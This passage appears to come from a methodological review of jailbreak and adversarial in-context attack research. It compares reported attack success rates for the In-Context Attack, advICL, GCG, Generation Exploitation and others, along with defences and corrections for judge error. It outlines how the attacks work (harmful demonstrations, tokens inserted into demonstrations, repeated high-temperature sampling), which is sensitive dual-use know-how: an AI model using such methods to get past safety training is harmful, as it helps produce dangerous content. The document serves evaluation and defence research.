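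Many of the differences in Nguyen and colleagues' results are smaller than that. Under the rubric, DeepInception scored 32 per cent on Vicuna, PAIR and GCG 34 per cent each, and the In-Context Attack 44 per cent. Fifty requests are too few to rank these four. The In-Context Attack beat the 24 per cent baseline by 20 points, but the interval runs from about 2 to 38, so the attack may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The reversal between DeepInception and rewriting is more certain, because both leads are well above their margins of 19 and 17 points.

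These margins are calculated as if the two samples were independent, although every attack was tested on the same 50 requests. Comparing the outcomes request by request would usually be more precise, but readers can do this only if the researchers publish the outcome for each request.

Five hundred cases can also be too few to detect a small difference. In the original study of the In-Context Attack, going from 15 to 20 demonstrations raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on AdvBench from 79 to 81 per cent. With about 500 requests, the margin of error on that difference is 5 points, so the last five demonstrations may have added nothing.

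AdvBench's repetition adds to the uncertainty. If requests for the same behaviour always succeeded or failed together, its 520 requests would give only as much information as its 58 distinct behaviours. The margin of error at a 50 per cent success rate would then be 13 points instead of 4, about the same as for the 50-request subset. The real margin is somewhere between 4 and 13 points.

These intervals do not account for the judge's mistakes, the choice of demonstrations or variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full benchmark once and do not claim that any of their differences are statistically significant.

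### The In-Context Attack across three papers

Wei and colleagues reported a 58 per cent success rate for the In-Context Attack on Llama-2-7B, with 10 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues used 20 demonstrations on a model of the same family and size and got 0 per cent. Their set-ups differed in at least six ways, and Nguyen and colleagues leave two further details unstated:

| | Wei and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
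|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10 | 20 |
| Source of demonstrations | AdvBench requests, with answers from a jailbroken Vicuna-7B | Not stated |
| Context window | 4,096 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| System message | Llama 2's official one, which is very long | Not stated |
| Sampling settings | The model's official ones | Temperature 0.8 |
| Test requests | About 500 | 50, with near-duplicates removed |
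| Judge | Refusal phrases and HarmBench's classifier, with people settling conflicts | Three automated judges, reported separately |
| Runs | Average of three | One |

The choice of judge is an unlikely cause of the gap, because all three of Nguyen and colleagues' judges gave 0 per cent and the refusal-phrase test found a refusal in every one of the 50 replies. The small sample cannot explain the gap either, since 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, far below 58 per cent. The extra demonstrations should have made the attack stronger, so they cannot explain the lower rate.

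A more plausible cause is that the context window cut off some of the 20 demonstrations. Wei and colleagues could use at most 15 with Vicuna, which suggests an average length of roughly 200 to 270 tokens. At that length, a 2,048-token window would hold only about seven to ten. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss whether their prompts exceeded the window, and their demonstrations may have been shorter.

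Lost demonstrations probably would not explain a rate of zero on their own. Wei and colleagues got 12 per cent on Llama 2 with only five demonstrations. If that were the true rate, the chance of no successes in 50 requests would be about 1 in 600. Either the cut did more than remove a few examples, for instance by breaking the conversation's layout, or something else also differed, such as the content of the demonstrations or the system message. Counting the tokens in the saved prompts and rerunning the attack with 10 demonstrations in a 4,096-token window would settle much of this.

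Zhou and colleagues compared their own method with the In-Context Attack, which they judged by searching responses for refusal phrases. On Vicuna-7B the attack scored 34 per cent with two demonstrations and 60 per cent with four, against a baseline of 7 per cent. Wei and colleagues had reported 45 per cent with five. Nguyen and colleagues, who also searched for refusal phrases, measured 40 per cent with 20, but their baseline was 30 per cent, so the 10-point gain was within sampling error.

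The choice of model made an even larger difference. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the In-Context Attack with four demonstrations scored 98 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a claim that the attack works or fails means little without the name of the model.

### The advICL retest

Classification results also differ between studies. Wang and colleagues reported that advICL, their attack on demonstration texts, had a 56 per cent success rate on SST-2 with LLaMA-7B and eight shots. When Zhou and colleagues retested the attack on LLaMA-13B, accuracy barely changed. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent, for all models from the two studies whose results help to explain the difference.

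| Model | Wang and colleagues, all reviews | Zhou and colleagues, positive reviews | Zhou and colleagues, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 92.2 → 40.2 | 82.7 → 99.8 | 92.4 → 8.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.8 → 27.4 | 94.6 → 94.2 | 82.6 → 80.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | Not tested | 95.8 → 97.5 | 90.0 → 87.6 |

The attack does seem to have failed on LLaMA-13B. If half of the 1,000 test reviews were negative, the margin of error on the 2.4-point fall would be about 4 points, so the attack may have had no effect. But when it was retested on LLaMA-7B, the model that Wang and colleagues had used, it made the model label almost every review positive.

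Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. That fits the two LLaMA models but not Vicuna-7B, which is the same size as LLaMA-7B and whose results hardly changed under attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, the attack succeeded on 67 per cent of the reviews that Vicuna-7B had labelled correctly before it.

The retest also used a different attack. Wang and colleagues chose among four kinds of edit, three to characters and one to whole words, and searched for the most damaging edits against each query. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues describe a single kind of edit, which imitates typing errors. They report attacking the same demonstrations as in their own method, but don't mention tuning the edits to each query. They may have prepared one set of edits and used it on every review.

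That would be much harder for the attacker and would help to reconcile the LLaMA-7B results. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, overall accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' figures falls from about 88 to 54 per cent, a relative drop of 38 per cent. When Wang and colleagues reused tampered demonstrations on new SST-2 queries, they measured relative drops of 24 and 41 per cent, depending on how they had prepared the demonstrations.

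The Vicuna-7B result remains unexplained because Wang and colleagues published no reuse results for that model. The weaker edits, the lack of tuning, a different version of Vicuna or a different instruction in the prompt could each explain it. An evaluator could separate the effects of the first two by running both sets of edits on the same copy of the model, with and without tuning for each query.

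## One attack tested on both task families

Zhou and colleagues ran one attack on film reviews from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes and on harmful requests from AdvBench, and tried the same kind of defence in both task families. Their study is a useful check on whether results in one family predict results in the other. The attack worked in both, but which model was more vulnerable and which version of the defence worked better varied from test to test.

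### The attack and its two targets

The attacker is again the publisher, who has full access to the model and adds a few tokens to each demonstration. The target output is the label "positive" in the sentiment tests and a compliant opening to the reply in the jailbreak tests.

The attacker prepares the tokens on only two film reviews, or four harmful requests, and then uses them on other queries. This is harder than the main advICL attack, which tunes its changes to each query.

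In the paper's printed examples, the attack adds one token after the review in each sentiment demonstration, but three tokens inside the answer in each jailbreak demonstration. The formal description, in which the extra tokens follow the input in both families, makes the two versions look more alike than they are.

### Which model is more vulnerable?

The table gives the four-demonstration results from the paper's 2025 revision, in per cent. For film reviews, the figures are recall on negative reviews before and after the attack. For AdvBench, they are the success rates of the bare request and of the attack. The figure in brackets is the share of correct behaviour that the attack removed, which is lost recall divided by clean recall for film reviews, and overturned refusals divided by all refusals for AdvBench.

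| Test | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | More affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4 → 19.0 (77) | 91.6 → 8.2 (91) | LLaMA |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 80.5 → 6.7 (92) | 95.7 → 33.8 (65) | Vicuna |
| AdvBench | 7.3 → 97.2 (97) | 2.2 → 62.0 (61), Instruct version | Vicuna |

An evaluator who ran only SST-2 would call LLaMA the more vulnerable model. Rotten Tomatoes gives the opposite answer, and so does AdvBench.

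These three tests provide no good evidence that the task family changes which model the attack harms more, because the ranking also changes between the two sentiment datasets. On SST-2, the attack destroyed 14 points more of LLaMA's correct behaviour than of Vicuna's. It destroyed 27 points less on Rotten Tomatoes and 36 points less on AdvBench, the jailbreak task. The Rotten Tomatoes result is much closer to the AdvBench result than to the SST-2 result, even though both sentiment datasets take their sentences from the same collection of film reviews.

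The attacker's search for tokens may explain part of the disagreement, since it can work better on one model or dataset than on another. Zhou and colleagues averaged their results over five random draws of demonstrations, which addresses variation from the demonstrations rather than from the search. Repeating the search several times for each model would show whether the ranking is stable.

The LLaMA column also contains two models. Zhou and colleagues used the base model for the film reviews and the safety-trained Instruct version for the harmful requests. The switch made sense because a base model has no trained refusals to break. But the Instruct model can label film reviews too, and unless it is tested on them, we cannot tell whether it shares the base model's weakness on SST-2.

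### Why each class needs its own figure

An attack that forces the model to always output one label leaves overall accuracy at 50 per cent on balanced reviews, or at $1/K$ with $K$ equally common labels. Random guessing would give the same figure, so overall accuracy cannot distinguish an attack that controls the model's output from one that makes it random.

The drop in overall accuracy can also make one model look more vulnerable than another when the attack worked equally well on both. With four demonstrations on SST-2, the attack made both GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7B label every review positive. If the test set is balanced, GPT2-XL's overall accuracy fell from 69 to 50 per cent and LLaMA-7B's from 83 to 50. LLaMA-7B's drop was larger only because it was more accurate before the attack. Recall for each class shows the equal effect, since both models scored 100 per cent on positive reviews and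 zero on negative ones.

The pattern is clearer with more labels. Zhou and colleagues also tested AG's News, a collection of news articles in four topics, with "tech" as the attacker's target. These are LLaMA-7B's results, in per cent:

| Topic | Clean, 4 shots | Attacked, 4 shots | Clean, 8 shots | Attacked, 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 68.2 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 29.6 |
| Sports | 96.8 | 20.0 | 97.4 | 56.0 |
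| Business | 66.6 | 0.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| Tech | 49.0 | 98.0 | 61.0 | 100 |

With four demonstrations, recall rose on technology articles and collapsed on the rest, as expected when an attack forces a single label. The attack was weaker with eight demonstrations, when the model still classified more than half of the sports articles correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that extra demonstrations make their attack easier, which holds for most of their sentiment results but not for this result on article topics.

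### What the added tokens contribute

The two task families use different baseline prompts. In classification, the baseline contains the same sort of demonstrations without the extra tokens. In the jailbreak test, it contains no demonstrations, so the rise from 7.3 to 97.2 per cent combines the effects of the harmful demonstrations and the tokens.

The In-Context Attack is the closer equivalent of a clean classification prompt because its harmful demonstrations have no added tokens. With four demonstrations, it scored 60 per cent on Vicuna and 1.5 per cent on LLaMA. Adding the tokens raised those scores by about 37 and 60 percentage points, respectively. Harmful examples alone were therefore enough for most of Vicuna's failures, while almost all of LLaMA's required the tokens. Vicuna's score had less room to rise, so the larger increase on LLaMA doesn't show that LLaMA is more vulnerable.

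Classification also needs a control with random tokens, which an earlier version of the paper included. The results with four demonstrations, again for recall on negative reviews, differed sharply between two models:

| Model and dataset | Clean | Random tokens | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 2.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 93.1 | 97.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, SST-2 | 91.9 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
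| LLaMA-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 91.6 | 15.2 | 0.0 |

The attacker's choice of tokens accounted for the whole effect on OPT-6.7B. On LLaMA-7B, random tokens produced two thirds of the effect on SST-2 and more than four fifths on Rotten Tomatoes.

Random tokens also reduced LLaMA-7B's recall on positive Rotten Tomatoes reviews, from 82 to 50 per cent. If the model had answered only "positive" or "negative", it would have called 85 per cent of the negative reviews positive but only half of the positive ones. More likely, many of its answers were neither label. The attack kept recall on positive reviews at 100 per cent, so unlike random tokens, it controlled the model's answer.

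### Baselines that don't agree

Vicuna's jailbreak baseline was 65.0 per cent in an earlier version of the paper but 7.3 per cent in the 2025 revision. The instruction at the start of the prompt may explain the difference. The earlier version used a neutral instruction to answer step by step. The revision's appendix describes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, although an example in the same appendix still has the neutral instruction.

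Accounting for the baseline can change which model looks more vulnerable. In the earlier version, the attack with four demonstrations reached a success rate of 91.5 per cent on Vicuna and 83.5 per cent on LLaMA-3-8B, whose baseline was 21.0 per cent. Vicuna's final rate was higher, but the attack overturned a slightly larger share of LLaMA's refusals (79 per cent, compared with 76 per cent of Vicuna's).

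The baseline for Mistral-7B is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues give it as 2.6 per cent in the revision's table and 42.6 per cent in its text. The In-Context Attack scored 98 per cent on that model, so the demonstrations added either about 95 points or about 55. An evaluator should leave Mistral-7B out of any comparison that uses the baseline until someone checks the original outputs.

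### How many requests were in the test?

Zhou and colleagues report 1,000 AdvBench test queries in the main text and a table, but 200 in a passage of the appendix. AdvBench has only 520 harmful instructions. Adding the dataset's harmful strings could bring the total to 1,000, but those strings are not requests.

One possible explanation is that they tested 200 requests five times, once for each random draw of demonstrations, and counted 1,000 replies. The published percentages, which include 7.3 and 97.2, are compatible with this. An average over five passes can give any multiple of 0.1 percentage points, while a single pass over 200 requests can give only multiples of 0.5.

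If that guess is right, the results are less precise than results from 1,000 independent requests, because five replies to one request carry less information than replies to five different requests. For LLaMA's 62 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3 points with 1,000 independent requests and 7 with 200. The 35-point gap between Vicuna and LLaMA is far larger than either margin. Any overlap with the four requests used to prepare the tokens could add at most 2 points, because four requests are 2 per cent of 200.

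### A rerun by another group

*BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares Zhou and colleagues' attack with a new one. Its attacker changes up to three tokens in each demonstration, keeps the new words close in meaning to the old ones, and must alter each demonstration as it arrives, without seeing later ones. The table gives jailbreak success rates on LLaMA-3.1, in per cent.

| Attack | 2 shots | 4 shots | 12 shots |
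|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' | 10.6 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| Chu and colleagues' | 7.9 | 17.4 | 43.6 |

The model's baseline in the rerun was 2.2 per cent, the same as in Zhou and colleagues' test. With four demonstrations, however, their attack scored 24.4 per cent in the rerun and 62.0 per cent in the original. Because the baselines match, a difference in how readily the model refuses unaltered requests probably did not cause the gap. Different demonstrations, a less thorough search for tokens or a different number of added tokens could each have weakened the attack. The rerun still supports the claim that tampered demonstrations can jailbreak this model, but 62 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often they succeed.

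On jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues' method did worse than earlier work with two and four demonstrations and better only with 12, although they write that it consistently outperforms earlier work. On AG's News with four demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues' attack did slightly better than theirs. So with four demonstrations the same attack is stronger on both task families, but a test with 12 could lead an evaluator to think that the stronger attack differs between them. Chu and colleagues' main classification results are for OPT models rather than LLaMA-3.1, so this comparison, too, changes the model along with the task family.

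### Where to put the clean demonstrations

Alongside their attack, Wei and colleagues proposed an In-Context Defense, which uses demonstrations to make a jailbreak less likely. Zhou and colleagues proposed a similar defence, in which the operator adds clean demonstrations to the prompt, either before or after the tampered ones.

The sentiment and news results below come from the earlier version of the paper, and the Vicuna result comes from the 2025 revision. All are attack success rates in per cent.

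| Model and dataset | No defence | Clean first | Clean last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 98.2 | 44.9 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, SST-2 | 100 | 49.1 | 98.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 53.1 | 99.8 |
| OPT-6.7B, AG's News | 65.6 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, AG's News | 82.8 | 42.2 | 88.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | 97.2 | 86.0 | 4.3 |

In classification, putting the clean demonstrations first usually worked better. Against jailbreaks, putting them last worked far better.

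The defence reduced the attack's success rate to 4 per cent on jailbreaks and about 50 per cent on the reviews, but the two rates should not be compared directly. The sentiment rates appear to be the share of all reviews that the model labelled positive, including the ones that really were positive. For OPT-6.7B on SST-2, the attacked model labelled 98.4 per cent of positive reviews and 98.0 per cent of negative ones positive, which averages to the 98.2 in the table. On balanced data, a perfect classifier would score 50 per cent on this measure, or 25 per cent with four topics. LLaMA-7B's 49.1 per cent could therefore mean that the defence undid the attack completely or that the model was guessing. Only the recall for each class would show which.

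The best defence also varied between classification tasks. Zhou and colleagues tried Onion, an existing filter that removes words that look out of place. With LLaMA-7B, it left the attack's success rate at 99.6 per cent on SST-2 but reduced it to 9.8 per cent on AG's News, well below the rate with clean demonstrations as the defence. How well a defence works also depends on the attack. When Chu and colleagues put clean demonstrations first on SST-2, their own attack lost less of its success than Zhou and colleagues' did. But shuffling the demonstrations could weaken Chu and colleagues' attack, because it relies on position.

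### What "clean" meant

In the sentiment tests, a clean demonstration is a real review with its correct label and no added tokens. Zhou and colleagues do not specify what answers the clean demonstrations contained in the jailbreak tests. There are three obvious possibilities:

- Harmful requests with harmful answers, minus the added tokens, would be the literal equivalent of the sentiment version.
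- Harmless requests with helpful answers would be clean in the everyday sense.
- Harmful requests with refusals would show the model the right behaviour, as a correct label does.

The literal equivalent is hard to reconcile with the results. It would add the In-Context Attack to the prompt, and four such demonstrations had raised the success rate on Vicuna to 60 per cent. The defence reduced the rate to 4.3 per cent, below the 7.3 per cent for a bare request. With a rate that low, the defence's demonstrations were most likely refusals. They could have been harmless examples, but this is less likely, since such examples reduced harmful compliance in only two of Dai and Patel's four models.

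On the reviews, the defence added correctly labelled examples of the same task as the tampered demonstrations, whose labels were also correct. But in the jailbreak test, if the clean demonstrations were refusals, the defence introduced a behaviour that contradicted every tampered demonstration.

### Why the order might matter

Zhou and colleagues explain the classification result through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of the prompt. In an example from SST-2, LLaMA-7B's attention went mainly to the front of the demonstrations, so clean demonstrations had more influence there. This is weak evidence because it is an illustration on one model, and a large attention weight does not prove that a token caused the answer. If the explanation were right, clean demonstrations should also work better first in a jailbreak test, but the reverse happened.

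Recency could explain the result for Vicuna but not the one for reviews. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations had the most effect just before the request, so it makes sense that refusals in that position would protect Vicuna. But if the latest examples always counted most, clean reviews should also have worked better last.

Differences between models could explain why the two results differ. Qiu and colleagues found that edited demonstrations did the most damage at the end of the prompt in one Llama model and at the start in another. LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B are base models, while Vicuna was trained on conversations and may give more weight to the latest turns. The change in what "clean" meant is at least as plausible an explanation, because a refusal just before a harmful request is close to a direct instruction to refuse again. The published results are not enough to tell these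 explanations apart.

An experiment with six conditions could separate them. The evaluator would run the jailbreak test on one chat model with all three kinds of clean demonstration, placing each kind before the tampered demonstrations in one condition and after them in another. Testing both orders on film reviews with the same model would then show whether the preferred position still depended on the task family.

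### A matched design

To attribute a difference to the task family, an evaluator has to keep everything else as similar as the tasks allow. The main changes to Zhou and colleagues' set-up would be:

| Feature | Zhou and colleagues' tests | Matched design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base LLaMA for reviews, Instruct for requests | The same Instruct model and chat format for both |
| Added tokens | One per demonstration in the sentiment example, three in the jailbreak example | The same number, in the same part of each demonstration |
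| Queries used to prepare the tokens | Two reviews, four requests | The same number, all excluded from the test |
| Comparison prompt | Demonstrations without tokens for reviews, a bare request for jailbreaks | Both kinds of prompt in both families |
| Clean demonstrations in the defence | Correct labels for reviews, unspecified for jailbreaks | Correct labels for reviews, refusals for jailbreaks |
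| Test size | 1,000 reviews, and either 200 or 1,000 requests | The same number of distinct items and repeats |

The attacker's access and the number of demonstrations should stay the same too, as they did in the original. Each task family also needs a run with random tokens, and each token search needs several repeats.

The two task families cannot be scored in exactly the same way, because classification has a list of labels and jailbreaks produce free text. The evaluator can make the scores more comparable by recording, for both families, whether the model produced the attacker's exact target and whether it behaved wrongly in any way. For a jailbreak, this means checking whether the response starts with the attacker's chosen opening and whether a judge rates the answer as harmful.

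A classification task built from harmful requests would make the two task families even more similar. The model would label each request "harmful" or "harmless", and the attacker would try to make it answer "harmless". In a separate run, the model would receive the same requests and either answer or refuse. Because both runs would use the same requests, a difference in subject matter, such as film reviews versus crime, could not explain a difference in their results.

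Finally, the design needs at least two datasets in each family, and preferably more. If Zhou and colleagues had used only SST-2 and AdvBench, the ranking of these two models would have seemed to reverse cleanly between families. But the ranking also reversed between SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which are both sets of film reviews.

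## When attack success rates can be compared

Suppose an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time on film reviews and 20 per cent on harmful requests, in tests that are otherwise as similar as the tasks allow. Whether comparing these rates is informative depends on what each one estimates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for jailbreaks, and most of their reasoning also applies to classification.

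### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate survival rates among future patients. The true rate among future patients is called the estimand, the quantity being estimated. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, the estimands would not match, and a bigger trial would not fix the mismatch.

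Three things fix the estimand of a jailbreak rate:

- The success criterion says which replies count as harmful. The judge is only a stand-in for it.
- The distribution of goals is the whole population of requests that interests the evaluator. The request set is a sample from it.
- The attack conditions include what the attacker can see and change, the model's settings and the number of attempts.

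A comparison then has to meet two conditions. The estimands must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its own estimand well, which is measurement validity.

Using the same procedure for both tests doesn't guarantee either condition, and both can still be met with different procedures. For example, a test for toxic language in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different questions in English and French. Classification and jailbreak tests could likewise use different scoring methods if they measured the same thing, but they don't share a definition of success, since success means a wrong label in one and a harmful answer in the other.

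An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests chosen for the test. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests, based on companies' usage policies, includes ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with OpenAI's policy at the time and found one request whose answer would clearly have broken it, seven borderline requests, and two plainly acceptable ones. The original study had reported success rates above 80 per cent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is weak evidence that either model was unsafe.

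### Best of 392 against a single reply

The Generation Exploitation attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, which adds tokens to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. GCG ran 500 search steps, but the judge evaluated only one reply, from the final step. Generation Exploitation's rate of 0.89 therefore roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates the chance that a single reply does. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts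 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the judge would evaluate replies to 392 of the prompts GCG produced during its search.

They also repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. The single-reply success rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which made them more likely to succeed at least once over repeated tries.

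In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study scored 88 per cent on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60. The judges differed, so the 5-point difference means little. Still, an attack that needs 50 attempts should have to do better than sending the same request 50 times without a jailbreak.

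### How judge errors enter the rate

Now suppose the estimands match. The judge's errors still affect each rate, in the way already described for competing attacks. With $a$ for the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) for the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (false positive rate) for the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,a + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-a)$$

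Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes accepted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly accepted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

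For system B, the calculation is $0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge applies a looser standard to B's replies. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed this.

Automatic judges can make large errors. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and according to the published counts they agreed with the judge on only 1,437. The sample includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which creates many opportunities for judging errors. The study then tested four other judges on a balanced sample and found that their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and was often close to chance.

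### Correcting a rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The corrected rate is $(0.46-0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$ for system A and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$ for system B, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The evaluator labels some replies by hand to estimate the TPR and FPR.

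Hand labels are expensive, and a small sample of them adds uncertainty. Let $r$ be the reported rate on $n$ replies, and suppose that the evaluator has hand-labelled $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures. Without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, the variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{a^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}\right]$$

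With 500 test replies and 100 hand labels of each kind, the corrected rate for system B has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points. The uncorrected rate has a margin of 4 points, but the rate is biased.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because TPR and FPR are then almost equal and dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true attack success rate.

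Using the judge's error rates from another model or attack is also risky. If the evaluator averaged the judge's error rates over systems A and B and applied the averages to both, the corrected success rates would be 38 and 62 per cent, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's errors can reverse a comparison between real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model no longer confidently ranked Gemma lower, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A different method, which starts from the hand labels and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the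 estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

The hand labels also have to include replies that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has labels only for flagged replies, which show how many of those were harmful but not how many harmful replies the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that the judge's error rates must refer to the same unit as the reported rate. Error rates for single replies cannot correct a best-of-50 rate, because a judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

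With unsuitable error rates, a corrected rate can fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within set limits, cuts such values off at 0 and 100 per cent and presents the correction as a check beside its main results. Using the correction as a check is sensible, but the evaluator should also publish the corrected value before the cut-off, because an impossible result is a sign that the error rates don't fit.

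### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model received 264 requests, both in plain form and rewritten with jailbreaks. The results cover 11 undisclosed attacks. The same automatic judge scored both versions.

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. The benchmark calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

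| Type of harm | Gap (points) | Plain request, unsafe (%) | Under attack, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
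| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |
| All | 7.57 | 11.08 | 18.65 |

Publishing both rates shows that requests about intellectual property had the highest rate of unsafe replies under attack, but the attacks raised the rate most for requests about violent crimes. Neither figure describes everyday use, because the team chose requests that most models in a trial run handled safely but at least two did not.

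The judge is the weak point. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. Putting these figures into the correction for plain requests gives

$$\frac{0.1108-0.379}{0.836-0.379} = -0.59$$

The attacked rate comes out at −0.42. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe replies would label about 38 per cent of a perfectly safe model's replies unsafe, far above both published rates. The measured error rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark's replies as a whole. The human-labelled set consisted of 859 replies to jailbreak prompts built from only 15 requests. It may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the benchmark did.

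The 7.57-point gap is therefore uncertain. If the judge wrongly flags more replies to rewritten requests than to plain ones, some of the gap is judge error. The judge's errors could also have made the gap look smaller than it is. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had fewer unsafe replies with attacks than without them, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues cannot tell whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand them or gave replies that the judge misclassified.

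### The two families as probabilities

The same framework shows how far apart the usual classification and jailbreak rates are. Let $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ be the model's labels before and after tampering, $y$ the correct label, $R'$ the reply to a harmful request under attack, and $S$ the true success criterion. The rates estimate

$$a_{\text{class}} = P(\hat{y}' \neq y \mid \hat{y} = y), \qquad a_{\text{jail}} = P(S(R') = 1)$$

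The vertical bar means "given that", so the classification rate covers only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. The jailbreak rate normally covers every request in the set.

| Mismatch | Classification | Jailbreak | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Texts labelled correctly before the attack | All harmful requests | Keep only requests refused before the attack |
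| Starting rate | Zero, because of the filter | The baseline rate, which can be high | The same filter, or paired rates |
| Chance level | Guessing gives many wrong labels | Random text almost never answers a request | Controls in each family |
| Scoring | An exact label | A fallible judge | Judge error rates for each model and attack |
| Attempts | Often a long search for each query | Often one reply | Results at several budgets |
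| Harm | Usually slight for film reviews | Potentially serious | No statistical remedy |

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used the first remedy. They tested six classification tasks and one jailbreak task with attacks that add tokens to the end of the prompt. For both kinds of task, they scored only items that the model had handled correctly before the attack. Both success rates therefore start at zero, but the filter can select very different items for different models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56 per cent of the harmful requests before the attack, so its success rate was measured on little more than half of them. The 14-billion-parameter version refused 98 per cent.

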